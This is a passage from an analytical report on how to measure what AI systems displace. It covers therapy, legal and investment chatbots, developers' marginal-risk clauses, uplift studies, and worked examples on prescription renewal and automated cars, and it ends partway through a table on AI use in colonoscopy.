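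Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. About 84 percent used it most often for productivity, and only 3 percent of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of an AI. In written answers about their social lives, 7.7 percent of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42 percent noticed little or no change. A chatbot can apparently displace human contact even when its user only wants an answer. The relative or colleague also loses a conversation, but the study measured only the users.

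The effect is small and the experiment has weaknesses. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, who could earn a much larger bonus. Correcting for the uneven dropout gave similar results. Participants also knew what they had given up, and all had agreed in advance to go without AI for $40 a week. People who depend on a chatbot for company might have refused, and losing it could be worst for them.

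### Search summaries

A web search is the most common alternative to asking a chatbot, but search has changed since Google began placing AI summaries above its results. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the Google searches of 900 US adults. On pages with a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits and a link inside the summary in only 1 percent. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits.

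Some of that difference probably reflects the searches themselves. Google shows summaries more often for full questions, which people may be able to settle without clicking. Even without a summary, people clicked no ordinary result in 85 percent of visits. A summary therefore tends to replace a glance at headlines and short extracts, and seldom replaces a careful reading of an official page.

How Google's AI summaries compare with its featured snippets matters more than whether either is perfect. A featured snippet is an extract from a single web page that Google displays near the top of the results. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) checked 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. When a summary and a snippet appeared together, they were inconsistent in 33 percent of cases. Medical safeguards appeared in 11 percent of summaries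 and 7 percent of snippets. Either could easily mislead a parent who relied on it.

### Going to court without a lawyer

American courts have better records of what people do with automated advice, because every lawsuit creates a file. *The New Pro Se* (2026) analyses about 2.8 million federal civil cases and finds that the share brought by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3 percent before generative AI to 16.9 percent after it.

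The rise in that share could reflect induced use or substitution for a professional. If the number of plaintiffs with lawyers stayed the same, the number without lawyers grew by about 60 percent, and the extra cases are induced use because nobody brought them before. If the total number of cases stayed the same, the rise is substitution, and between 5 and 6 in every 100 plaintiffs now go without a lawyer when they would once have had one. One researcher told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that nobody has been able to say whether AI is bringing cases that would not otherwise have reached court.

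AI may not have caused the rise in self-representation. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises a paper that attributed a similar increase to AI. The response argues that the paper ignored older causes, such as the state of the economy, and relied on unreliable software to detect AI writing.

Plaintiffs without lawyers do not seem to be doing better in court. MLex reports that judges dismissed about 60 percent of their cases before AI and 63 percent since, while the share that settled rose from roughly 20 to 23 percent. Fewer than 1 percent win. Whether AI helped the new plaintiffs depends on what they would otherwise have done. If they would have dropped their claims, even a small chance of a settlement is better than nothing. With 60 percent more cases and a slightly higher settlement rate, the number of settlements would have grown by more than 80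 percent. Some of those would be payments by blameless defendants avoiding the cost of a trial. Weak cases also delay other people's, so total harm could rise even if the plaintiffs gained.

*Artificial Access to Justice* comes closest to comparing litigants with and without AI help. It uses software to flag complaints that appear AI-drafted, and finds that they contain more citations but are more likely to be dismissed and end at earlier stages. The flagged complaints also come disproportionately from first-time filers, who may have weaker cases or make more procedural mistakes whoever drafts the complaint, so the comparison does not show that AI made their chances worse. It also leaves out people who asked a chatbot about a hopeless claim and decided not to sue.

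A randomised trial would avoid these problems. Stanford University (2026) describes one already under way of a redesigned eviction notice combined with text reminders and free remote access to court documents. Researchers could test a legal chatbot the same way, comparing tenants given the chatbot with tenants who receive only the ordinary notice. They could then count how many in each group responded in time and how many kept their homes.

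### Automated investment advice

Financial records can show what investors did before and after they took automated advice. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied customers of an Indian brokerage that introduced a tool for designing share portfolios. The tool was a conventional optimiser rather than a chatbot, and it mostly replaced the customers' own judgement.

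The tool mainly helped customers who had been investing badly. Those who had held fewer than five stocks spread their money more widely, took less risk and earned better returns. Those who had held more than ten were already diversified, and they traded more after adopting the tool with no improvement in average performance.

The study does not cover people who would have paid an adviser or left their money in the bank. At 3 percent inflation, cash that earns no interest loses about 45 percent of its purchasing power in 20 years, so a mediocre portfolio could easily do better. For someone who would otherwise have paid a human adviser 1 percent a year, an automated service at 0.25 percent leaves about 16 percent more after 20 years if the investments perform equally well. But a good adviser may stop a client from selling everything in a crash, and one such sale could cost more than the fees.

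### When a wrong answer delays a better one

The table compares the four uses on who their users were before, whether the AI replaces a person, and what happens if its advice is wrong.

| Use | Likely situation without AI | Substitute or complement | Cost of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Often untreated, though some would have found a therapist | Either; trials mostly enrol people who are not in therapy | Symptoms may worsen, with a small risk of suicide |
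| Companionship | Most have friends; many scroll when lonely | Unclear, with some evidence of displaced contact | Friendships may weaken gradually |
| Legal help | No lawyer, or a claim never brought | Unknown | A missed deadline can end the case |
| Investing | Own judgement, cash or a paid adviser | A substitute for own judgement in the Indian study | Losses accumulate and may go unnoticed for years |

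Delay is most dangerous in law because its effects can be irreversible. If a chatbot tells a tenant that she has 30 days to respond to an eviction lawsuit when she has five, she may lose her home before she speaks to a lawyer. But if she would never have responded anyway, the error does not change the outcome. It harms only tenants who would otherwise have learned the right deadline, who probably have a lawyer or a well-informed friend.

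Bad advice can leave someone worse off than no advice, even when nothing better was available. In many US states, a small payment on a debt too old for the creditor to sue over can restart the period in which a lawsuit is possible. Someone who ignores the creditor's letters stays protected by the expired deadline, but may lose that protection if a chatbot persuades them to send $20 as a sign of good faith.

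## When the alternative is another AI system

Someone who cannot get an answer from one chatbot can usually try another, which may be more careful or less so. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, take this into account when deciding whether to release a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A developer may argue that one more model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

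*Marginal risk* is the risk a new AI model adds relative to a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) contrast it with absolute risk, the total amount of risk. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than absolute risk because catastrophes are too rare to provide a reliable rate.

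Whether a model's marginal risk is low depends on how much of its misuse would otherwise have happened with another tool. If criminals use a model in 100 attacks, and 90 of those would have happened anyway and done as much damage, the model adds 10. If only 30 would have happened anyway, it adds 70. Testing the model alone cannot show how many attacks would have happened without it.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

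*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently specify which they used. Other possible baselines include human performance, the developer's own previous model and the process that an AI system would replace, as in *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

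OpenAI and Anthropic compare models with different past baselines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets one threshold for chemical and biological weapons by how much a model helps a novice compared with "tools available in 2021", before ChatGPT existed. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023, which include GPT-4.

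The choice matters most when models improve in small steps. Suppose that before AI, 20 in every 1,000 attempts at some serious crime succeeded, and that each new model raises the success rate by 20 percent over the best model already available.

| Best model available | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Rise over the previous model | Rise over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | | |
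| Model 1 | 24 | 20% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 28.8 | 20% | 44% |
| Model 5 | 49.8 | 20% | 149% |
| Model 10 | 123.8 | 20% | 519% |

If a regulator allowed each model to raise the success rate by up to 25 percent over the previous model, all ten models would pass, although attempts would end up succeeding six times as often as before. A rule against doubling the pre-AI success rate would stop the fourth model. Comparing each model only with the previous one would also let a developer get a large advance approved by dividing it into several small releases.

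Each post-AI comparison in the table is still accurate. If the tenth developer withheld its model, criminals would use the ninth, and about 103 attempts in 1,000 would succeed instead of 124. Withholding the model would prevent only a sixth of the successes. But those 21 successes per 1,000 attempts are more than the total before AI, so a small percentage reduction can still prevent a large amount of harm.

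*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could allow total risk to rise undetected. A pre-AI baseline makes the rise visible, but it doesn't reliably show whether withholding a particular model would reduce harm. Once several dangerous models are in wide use, a new model could look too risky against a pre-AI baseline even if it was safer than all of them and would draw users away from them.

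### What developers' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing the most serious AI risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives Anthropic's current wording and the wording they found for the other five.

| Developer and version | How other models enter the decision |
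|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | May justify going ahead partly by "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust security if a model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" |
| Meta, February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a threat "would not occur without this particular model" |
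| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including "currently available open-weights models" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to "other publicly available research or existing tools" |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's wording for making the company's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. Under Meta's test, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would count as critical, because without one, the other would still make the attack possible.

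Under its clause, OpenAI says it would first confirm that the rival's release had changed the risks, announce any adjustment publicly, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared, and it may not last. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

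In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

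Under the current version, Anthropic has to publish extra analysis if it finds that AI poses a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. The analysis includes what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's August 2026 risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report* and welcomed its coverage of both absolute and marginal risk.

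The same policy can also require more caution when competitors are behind. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A delay could then prevent most of the harm, because criminals would have no comparable model to switch to.

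In its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, GovAI still preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company would not keep.

### Do a rival's weak safeguards justify weaker ones?

The argument for these clauses is that a company that spends months strengthening its safeguards may prevent very few attacks if anyone can download an equally capable model that has none. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

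A careful developer can also reduce harm by taking users from a less careful one. Withdrawing the careful developer's chatbot would make people less safe if more than the break-even share of its uses would go to the rival instead.

Both arguments require the developer to know how its model compares with the rival's, which it may not know. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it had not yet established whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. A company that struggles to measure its own model will know even less about a competitor's. Safeguards are also hard to compare because companies keep some of them secret. Williams and colleagues note that the frameworks do not explain how developers would make these comparisons.

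An accurate comparison of two models does not show which one a criminal would have used. Suppose only 40 percent of the people who would misuse a famous chatbot know about, and can run, a little-known model without safeguards. If the chatbot's developer removes its safeguards because "the information is already out there", the developer gives new help to the other 60 percent. Some of the 40 percent may also benefit by using the chatbot as a complement to the little-known model rather than a substitute, because two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either is alone.

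The substitution argument is weakest for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice or encouraging someone to attempt suicide. Williams and colleagues point out that these harms grow with the number of people exposed. If a company with 100 million users weakens its chatbot's protections, most of those users would otherwise have kept using the same chatbot with the protections in place. The change therefore puts them at greater risk, even if a rival's chatbot is just as bad.

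Marginal risk can look especially small when developers share the same risk. Suppose ten developers train their models in the same way, and there is a 10 percent chance that this method has a flaw that would lead any one of the models to cause a catastrophe. If one developer stops, the chance is still 10 percent, so each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though the chance would fall to zero if all ten stopped. If the risks were independent, each developer would make a clear difference. For example, if one model had a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second such model would raise the chance that at least one escapes to 1.99 percent.

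Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to a legal problem about asbestos. A worker has spent time in five companies' mines, and exposure in any two of them was enough to cause cancer. Each company could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable, even though none could have prevented the harm alone. If no single AI developer can reduce the risk by stopping, a regulator has to act on all of them together.

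Finally, if every company may weaken its safeguards when a competitor does, the least careful company can set the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this, but a company could keep such a promise by being only slightly safer than a reckless rival. Other industries do not usually allow this. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

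A rival's model may still matter despite these objections. If a powerful open-weight model is famous, free and easy to run, a developer that restricts the same information may achieve little. But the objections show that the developer needs evidence about the people who would misuse its model, not just evidence that another model exists.

### Where refused users go

The same problem arises each time a chatbot refuses a request. The user may rephrase the question, try another chatbot, search the web or give up. If many users go to a less careful system, strict refusals can increase harm.

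Suppose people ask whether two medicines are safe together. Suppose also that an AI system's careful answers lead to 2 harms per 10,000 questions, a less careful chatbot's answers lead to 8, and giving up after a refusal leads to 1, mostly because people who give up decide not to combine the medicines. Refusing then increases harm if more than one in seven refused users goes to the less careful chatbot, since (2 − 1) / (8 − 1) is about 14 percent. If people who give up usually take the medicines anyway and suffer 5 harms per 10,000, refusing increases harm whether users give up or go to the other chatbot.

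This reasoning does not apply to a person who wants to build a weapon. The careful chatbot's help would presumably be about as dangerous as anyone else's, so refusing cannot make that request more dangerous, and it prevents harm whenever the person gives up or gets less useful help elsewhere. One possible exception is that a developer that watches for suspicious users may lose track of someone who switches to a model running on their own computer.

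If a security researcher gets tired of refusals and cancels a subscription, hundreds of harmless conversations may move to the other system along with the one that worried the developer. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its models' filters, which should make this less likely.

Nobody seems to have measured how often users turn to another AI system after one refuses their request. A developer can see from its logs that a user rephrased a request or stopped using the product, but not that the user got an answer from a competitor. The claim that refused users go elsewhere and the claim that they give up are therefore both still assumptions.

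### Control groups with only the internet

Researchers can measure part of the displacement directly with "uplift" studies, which give people a task and vary the tools they may use. One group works with an AI model, and a control group works with only the internet and other ordinary tools. The control group's results estimate what the first group would have achieved without the model. For dangerous subjects, researchers use a safe task that needs similar skills.

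In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model did not help, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The paper also recommends testing the AI alone, to see whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answer.

The ratio of success rates is easy to compare across tasks but can mislead when the question is total harm. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent has a ratio of 5 but adds only 4 successes per 1,000 attempts. One that raises it from 40 to 80 percent has a ratio of 2 but adds 400.

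Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing studies, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had weaknesses such as too few participants and missing control groups. They recommend recruiting enough people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns, such as a fivefold increase. A study sized to detect a fivefold increase could easily miss a 20 percent rise, which is the increase from each model to the next in the table of ten models above.

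The ordinary internet also now contains AI. Because of Google's AI summaries, a control group with "only the internet" may be using a language model without opening a chatbot. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed with the internet as it was before AI, 10 percent with today's search engines, and 20 percent with a new model. The success rate with the model is 4 times the rate with the old internet, but only 2 times the rate with today's search engines. If 20 percent later succeed with search engines and 30 percent with the next model, the second ratio falls to 1.5. Studies would then make new models look less and less dangerous, even though more people succeed each year.

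Researchers who want a pre-AI baseline can block AI summaries and chatbots, but they cannot easily remove AI-written web pages or what participants have already learned from a chatbot. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools will therefore become harder to recreate each year. Researchers who want a post-AI baseline should let the control group use the best AI tools already available, because a determined criminal would use them too. Researchers who include both control groups in one study could estimate how much risk AI has added in total and how much of it comes from the new model.

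Even a study with a perfect control group doesn't measure induced use. The researchers choose the participants and tell them what to attempt, so they learn how much a model helps people who try, but not how many people would try. If a new model made a crime look so easy that three times as many people attempted it, each as likely to succeed as before, successful crimes would triple but the uplift ratio would be 1.

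## How a safety evaluation can model what a system displaces

An evaluator can estimate what a system displaces, and how that changes total harm, in eight steps:

1. State the decision, which may be to release, expand or restrict the system.
2. List what users would otherwise do, including nothing.
3. Choose one unit of harm that fits every alternative.
4. Estimate the displacement shares.
5. Estimate each alternative's risk for the people who would actually switch from it.
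6. Carry the uncertainty through to the result.
7. Report the break-even share beside the estimated share.
8. Keep measuring after release.

Suppose a health department must decide whether to let an AI service renew blood pressure prescriptions without a doctor. The service causes 12 serious harms, such as strokes or dangerous side effects, per 100,000 renewals. All the figures for this service are invented.

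| What users would otherwise have done | Displacement share | Serious harms per 100,000 renewals | Change in risk with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen a doctor | 60% | 6 | +6 |
| Used an online service with a human reviewer | 20% | 10 | +2 |
| Run out of tablets | 20% | 40 | −28 |

The displaced risk is 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 13.6 harms per 100,000 renewals. The AI's risk is 12, so it prevents 1.6 harms per 100,000 renewals even though it is twice as risky as a doctor. Users who would not have run out have an average displaced risk of 7, so the AI reduces harm only if more than (12 − 7) / (40 − 7), or about 15 percent, of users would otherwise have run out.

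### The decision and the alternatives

The decision determines whose alternatives matter. If the department is deciding whether to release the service, it needs to know what everyone who would use it would do without it. If it is deciding whether to let an existing service expand, it needs to know this only about the additional users, who may be quite different from current users.

Suppose an advertising campaign would double the number of renewals, and only 5 percent of the new users would otherwise have run out of tablets. If the rest would have used doctors and the online service in the same proportions as before, the AI adds about 3.4 harms per 100,000 new renewals, more than the 1.6 it prevents per 100,000 existing renewals. The department could reasonably approve the AI service and refuse the campaign.

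The list of alternatives should include waiting and other AI systems. The evaluator should also record which alternatives people use alongside the AI.

Running out of tablets is so dangerous that even a careless service could reduce harm, but the department doesn't have to accept a careless service for that reason. Besides approving or banning the service, it can require a better one. Suppose the service handles 100,000 renewals a month, and three months' work would cut its risk from 12 to 8 harms per 100,000 renewals. If the company can do the work while the service is running, the department should approve it now and set a deadline for the improvement. If the company will only do the work before approval, the delay allows 4.8 harms that the service would have prevented. The improved version makes up for these in about five weeks, because it prevents four more harms a month than the current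 one.

Waymo argues against waiting for perfect cars, citing a RAND Corporation model in which releasing automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But when cars are only slightly safer, a small error in estimating what they displace can change whether they appear to reduce total harm. If a car is 10 percent safer per mile than a human driver, at least 90 percent of its miles must replace human driving to keep total harm from rising, assuming its other miles displace no risk.

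### A unit that fits every alternative

Comparing a system with what it displaces requires a measure that covers the harms of both. Crashes per vehicle mile don't measure the danger of walking, and a count of missed emergencies leaves out a drug's side effects. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, which weights each year of life by how healthy the person is. If a stroke lowers someone's health from 0.9 to 0.6 for ten years, that person loses three quality-adjusted life years. People disagree about the weights, so an evaluator should also publish the numbers of deaths and injuries.

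The evaluation should cover people who do not use the system. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites 74 San Francisco Fire Department reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents injured anyone, but a patient can die because an ambulance was delayed, and no crash record would include that death.

Evaluators also need risks in a form they can average. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for studies of automated cars' crash records, advises reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose half of a robotaxi's miles replace drivers who crash once every million miles, and half replace drivers who crash once every 250,000 miles. Their average rate is 2.5 crashes per million miles, or one crash every 400,000 miles. Averaging the two distances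 instead gives one crash every 625,000 miles, which understates the displaced risk by more than a third.

### Estimating displacement shares

Developers cannot know what any one user would otherwise have done, but the calculation needs only the share of users who would have taken each alternative, and often a rough estimate is enough. If every reasonable method gives an estimate above 30 percent for the share of the prescription service's users who would have run out, the department does not need to know which method is best, because the break-even share is 15 percent. Developers also make promises that depend on counterfactuals. Vaccaro and colleagues note that OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats.

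The cheapest method is to ask users what they would have done without the system. The question should be about their most recent use, because people asked what they usually do tend to forget unusual occasions, and because a random sample of uses gives frequent users the right weight. It should be asked soon after that use and include "nothing" as an answer. The main bias is that people may describe what they think they should have done. If a third of the patients who would have run out of tablets say they would have seen a doctor, the estimated share who would have run out falls from 20 to 13 percent, and the service appears to raise harm when it in fact reduces harm.

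Competition authorities ask customers similar questions when two companies want to merge, to estimate the diversion ratio, the fraction of customers leaving one product who would switch to a particular other product. If the product disappears altogether, its diversion ratios equal the displacement shares, as long as buying nothing counts as an alternative. If its price rises slightly, the ratios describe only the customers who leave first, who probably have the best alternatives. An evaluator who uses price changes to study a chatbot may therefore underestimate how many users would have no help without it.

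The economists Christopher Conlon and Julie Holland Mortimer measured diversion directly by removing popular snacks from vending machines and recording what people bought instead. An AI company could do something similar by withdrawing a feature from a random group of users, though it should not withdraw help that someone may urgently need.

Choice models use the choices people make at different prices and waiting times to estimate what they would do in other circumstances. The simplest version, the logit model, assumes that if one option disappears, its users divide among the others in proportion to how popular those options already are. Suppose that among all patients due for a renewal, 10 percent use the AI, 72 percent see a doctor, 9 percent use the online service and 9 percent run out. The model predicts that without the AI, 80 percent of its users would see a doctor and only 10 percent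 would run out, which implies that the AI adds 2.2 harms per 100,000 renewals. But people may use the AI because they can't easily see a doctor. More elaborate models can account for such differences if researchers have data on how the AI's users differ from other patients.

When a service is rolled out in stages, researchers can measure what it displaces by comparing places that got it early with places that got it later. Economists have used the same approach to study Uber's effect on road deaths. If an AI system handles 1,000 prescription renewals a month in a county and 60 percent of them replace visits to doctors, doctors there should handle 600 fewer. The main source of bias is that companies choose where to launch, and demand for doctors may already be changing in those places. The effect may also be too small to detect. If doctors in the county normally handle 50,000 renewals a month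 and that number varies by 2 percent, or 1,000, a fall of 600 is within the usual variation.

An outage removes the service on a date that nobody chose to suit a study. The main bias is that people may put off what they wanted to do until the service returns, which makes "doing nothing" look more common than it would be if the service closed for good. An outage can also affect the alternatives. The San Francisco power cut that led Waymo to suspend its service in December 2025 also put out traffic lights and closed stations, so passengers' choices that day are a poor guide to what they would do on an ordinary day.

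The best method, when feasible, is to offer access at random. The department could offer the AI to half of 20,000 patients whose prescriptions are about to expire, leave the other half with usual care, and follow everyone's records.

| What patients did | Offered the AI | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI | 3,000 | 0 | +3,000 |
| Saw a doctor | 5,700 | 7,500 | −1,800 |
| Used the online service | 900 | 1,500 | −600 |
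| Ran out of tablets | 400 | 1,000 | −600 |

Dividing each decrease by the 3,000 patients who used the AI gives displacement shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent, and nobody has to be asked what they would have done. The result applies to people who accept such an offer, and this limit is the main source of bias if later users come to the service in other ways. The method also works less well once similar services are common, because patients in the usual-care group can find one on their own.

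Such a trial could measure displacement much more easily than harm. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 13.6 to 12 harms per 100,000, the department would need nearly eight million patients in each group, even if everyone offered the AI used it. It would have to combine the displacement shares from a small trial with risks estimated from larger sets of medical records.

### Switchers' risk and the uncertainty in the result

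The risk estimate from those records should be based on people similar to those who switch. Patients who would have run out of tablets may also take them less reliably. If a third of them don't take the tablets that the AI renews and keep their risk of 40, the group's average risk with the AI is about 21, not 12. The service then adds about 0.3 harms per 100,000 renewals instead of preventing 1.6.

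The displaced risk can also change as a service grows. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe an example from an automated fleet in San Francisco in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, they drove more in dense areas, and the human crash rate for the same mix of places was over 30 percent above the average. An evaluator who used the county average throughout would have overstated the displaced risk during early testing and understated it after the launch.

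Each estimate should therefore have a range. Suppose the prescription service's risk could be anywhere from 10 to 15 harms per 100,000 renewals, and the share of users who would have run out could be anywhere from 10 to 25 percent. The service's effect could then range from preventing about 5 harms per 100,000 renewals to adding nearly 5. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two are independent, the chance that the service reduces harm is about 55 percent. The department would learn about as much from measuring one number precisely as the other, so it should start with whichever is cheaper to measure.

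Some of the uncertainty comes from researchers' own choices. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues cite a study of Waymo's crashes in which about 48 percent changed either vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Counting these crashes nearly doubles the crash rate, so the checklist recommends showing how such choices change the result.

For studies that find no significant effect, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects larger than a limit set in advance. For the prescription service, the department might ask whether a study rules out an increase of more than one harm per 100,000 renewals.

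The report should put the break-even share next to the estimate. In this example, an estimated 20 percent of users (range 10 to 25 percent) would have run out, and the service needs about 15 percent (range 9 to 24 percent) to break even. A reader who doubts the survey can then see how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues advise publishing benchmarks before much mileage accumulates, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results. An evaluator could likewise publish the break-even share before surveying any users.

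Koopman and Widen object to relying on net risk because total harm can fall while one group becomes worse off. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. The prescription service has the same problem on a smaller scale. It reduces total harm but raises the risk for 80 percent of its users, because the entire benefit goes to the people who would otherwise have run out of tablets.

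An evaluator can reveal this by reporting the change in risk for each group, including people who do not use the system, as well as the total. Koopman and Widen go further and treat safety as a set of constraints, so that a system could fail by endangering one group even if it lowered harm overall. Such a rule protects pedestrians from being put at greater risk to make other people safer, but a strict version could block a service that saves many lives if it slightly raises the risk for a few people.

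Sometimes the department can avoid that choice. Suppose it requires the service to turn away patients who could easily get an appointment, and half of the patients who would have seen a doctor if the service didn't exist now see one. The service then prevents 3.4 harms instead of 1.6 for every 100,000 renewals it would have handled without the rule, and fewer people are worse off.

### What existing tests leave out

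MARIA, a framework for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces when nobody knows the right answers, defines marginal risk by subtraction:

> marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the baseline

Chen and colleagues apply it to an organisation in which two people score every application and a third steps in if their scores differ too much. The organisation wants an AI to replace one of the first two reviewers. The subtraction works well here because each AI review replaces one human review, and the number of applications probably doesn't depend on who reads them. A public chatbot has no fixed workload, so it replaces a doctor in some uses but nothing in others.

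MARIA could cover that case with a small addition. It already lets evaluators compare a system with several baselines, including people working alone and no system at all. If they weight each difference by its displacement share, the sum is exactly the change in harm per use:

> Σ s_j (r_A − r_j) = r_A − Σ s_j r_j

The harder problem is that MARIA measures proxies for risk instead of harm. For example, it counts consistent answers as a sign of lower risk, but a chatbot can consistently recommend the wrong dose.

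Researchers from companies including Waymo and Cruise, insurers' research bodies and universities wrote the RAVE checklist, which has fifteen recommendations. It requires researchers to address differences in how people and companies report crashes, and to count crashes and miles in matching units. None of the recommendations concerns which trips a service replaces. This is a limit on scope more than a mistake, because the checklist is for studies of crash rates. It also requires researchers to draw only conclusions that their study design supports. The checklist is now contributing to an international standard, which could include a recommendation that researchers state whether they have estimated displacement.

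European driving policy often uses a test called "positive risk balance". According to iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, Germany's ethics commission concluded that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. A newer United Nations regulation sets a higher standard, with a draft that requires performance "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the regulation in June.

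A system that passes against the stricter comparator is less likely to raise total harm, but it still could. Suppose a competent and careful driver crashes 40 percent less often than the average driver. If we ignore empty miles and assume that other trips displace no risk, a car that only just meets the UN standard reduces crashes if more than 60 percent of its miles replace miles driven by average drivers. A car 5 percent safer than average could pass the German test, but more than 95 percent of its miles would have to replace average drivers' miles for it to reduce crashes.

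Competent drivers' crash rate is also harder to measure. Waymo has compared its cars' ability to avoid collisions with that of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road, but says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Health technology assessment comes closest to the procedure described here. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on which treatments to provide, compares a new treatment with those the NHS already uses. Its committees also consider how the illness would develop without suitable treatment, so doing nothing can be one of the comparators. NICE uses quality-adjusted life years to express very different outcomes in one unit.

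But NICE mainly wants to know which option the NHS should offer to patients with a given condition, so it compares each option with the best of the others. This is a sensible guard against poor baselines, since a new drug can't look good only because some doctors still prescribe a bad one. The comparison does not predict what will happen when a product reaches people who would never have contacted the NHS. A chatbot could look worse than a GP appointment and still reduce harm among those people.

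Health economists estimate displacement when they forecast what a treatment will cost. Under professional guidelines for budget impact analysis, they should consider whether a new treatment will replace existing ones, be added to them, or reach patients who currently have no treatment. These three cases correspond to substitutes, complements and induced use. Evaluators of medical AI could use the same forecasts to estimate harm as well as spending.

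### When the alternatives change

All these methods treat the risk of the alternatives as fixed, but a successful system can make its alternatives more dangerous. Doctors who rely on AI may lose skill, for example, and a bus company that loses passengers may run fewer buses.

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. The centres used the AI for only some examinations, so the researchers could see how well the doctors worked without it.

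| Examinations | Number | Found at least one precancerous growth |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
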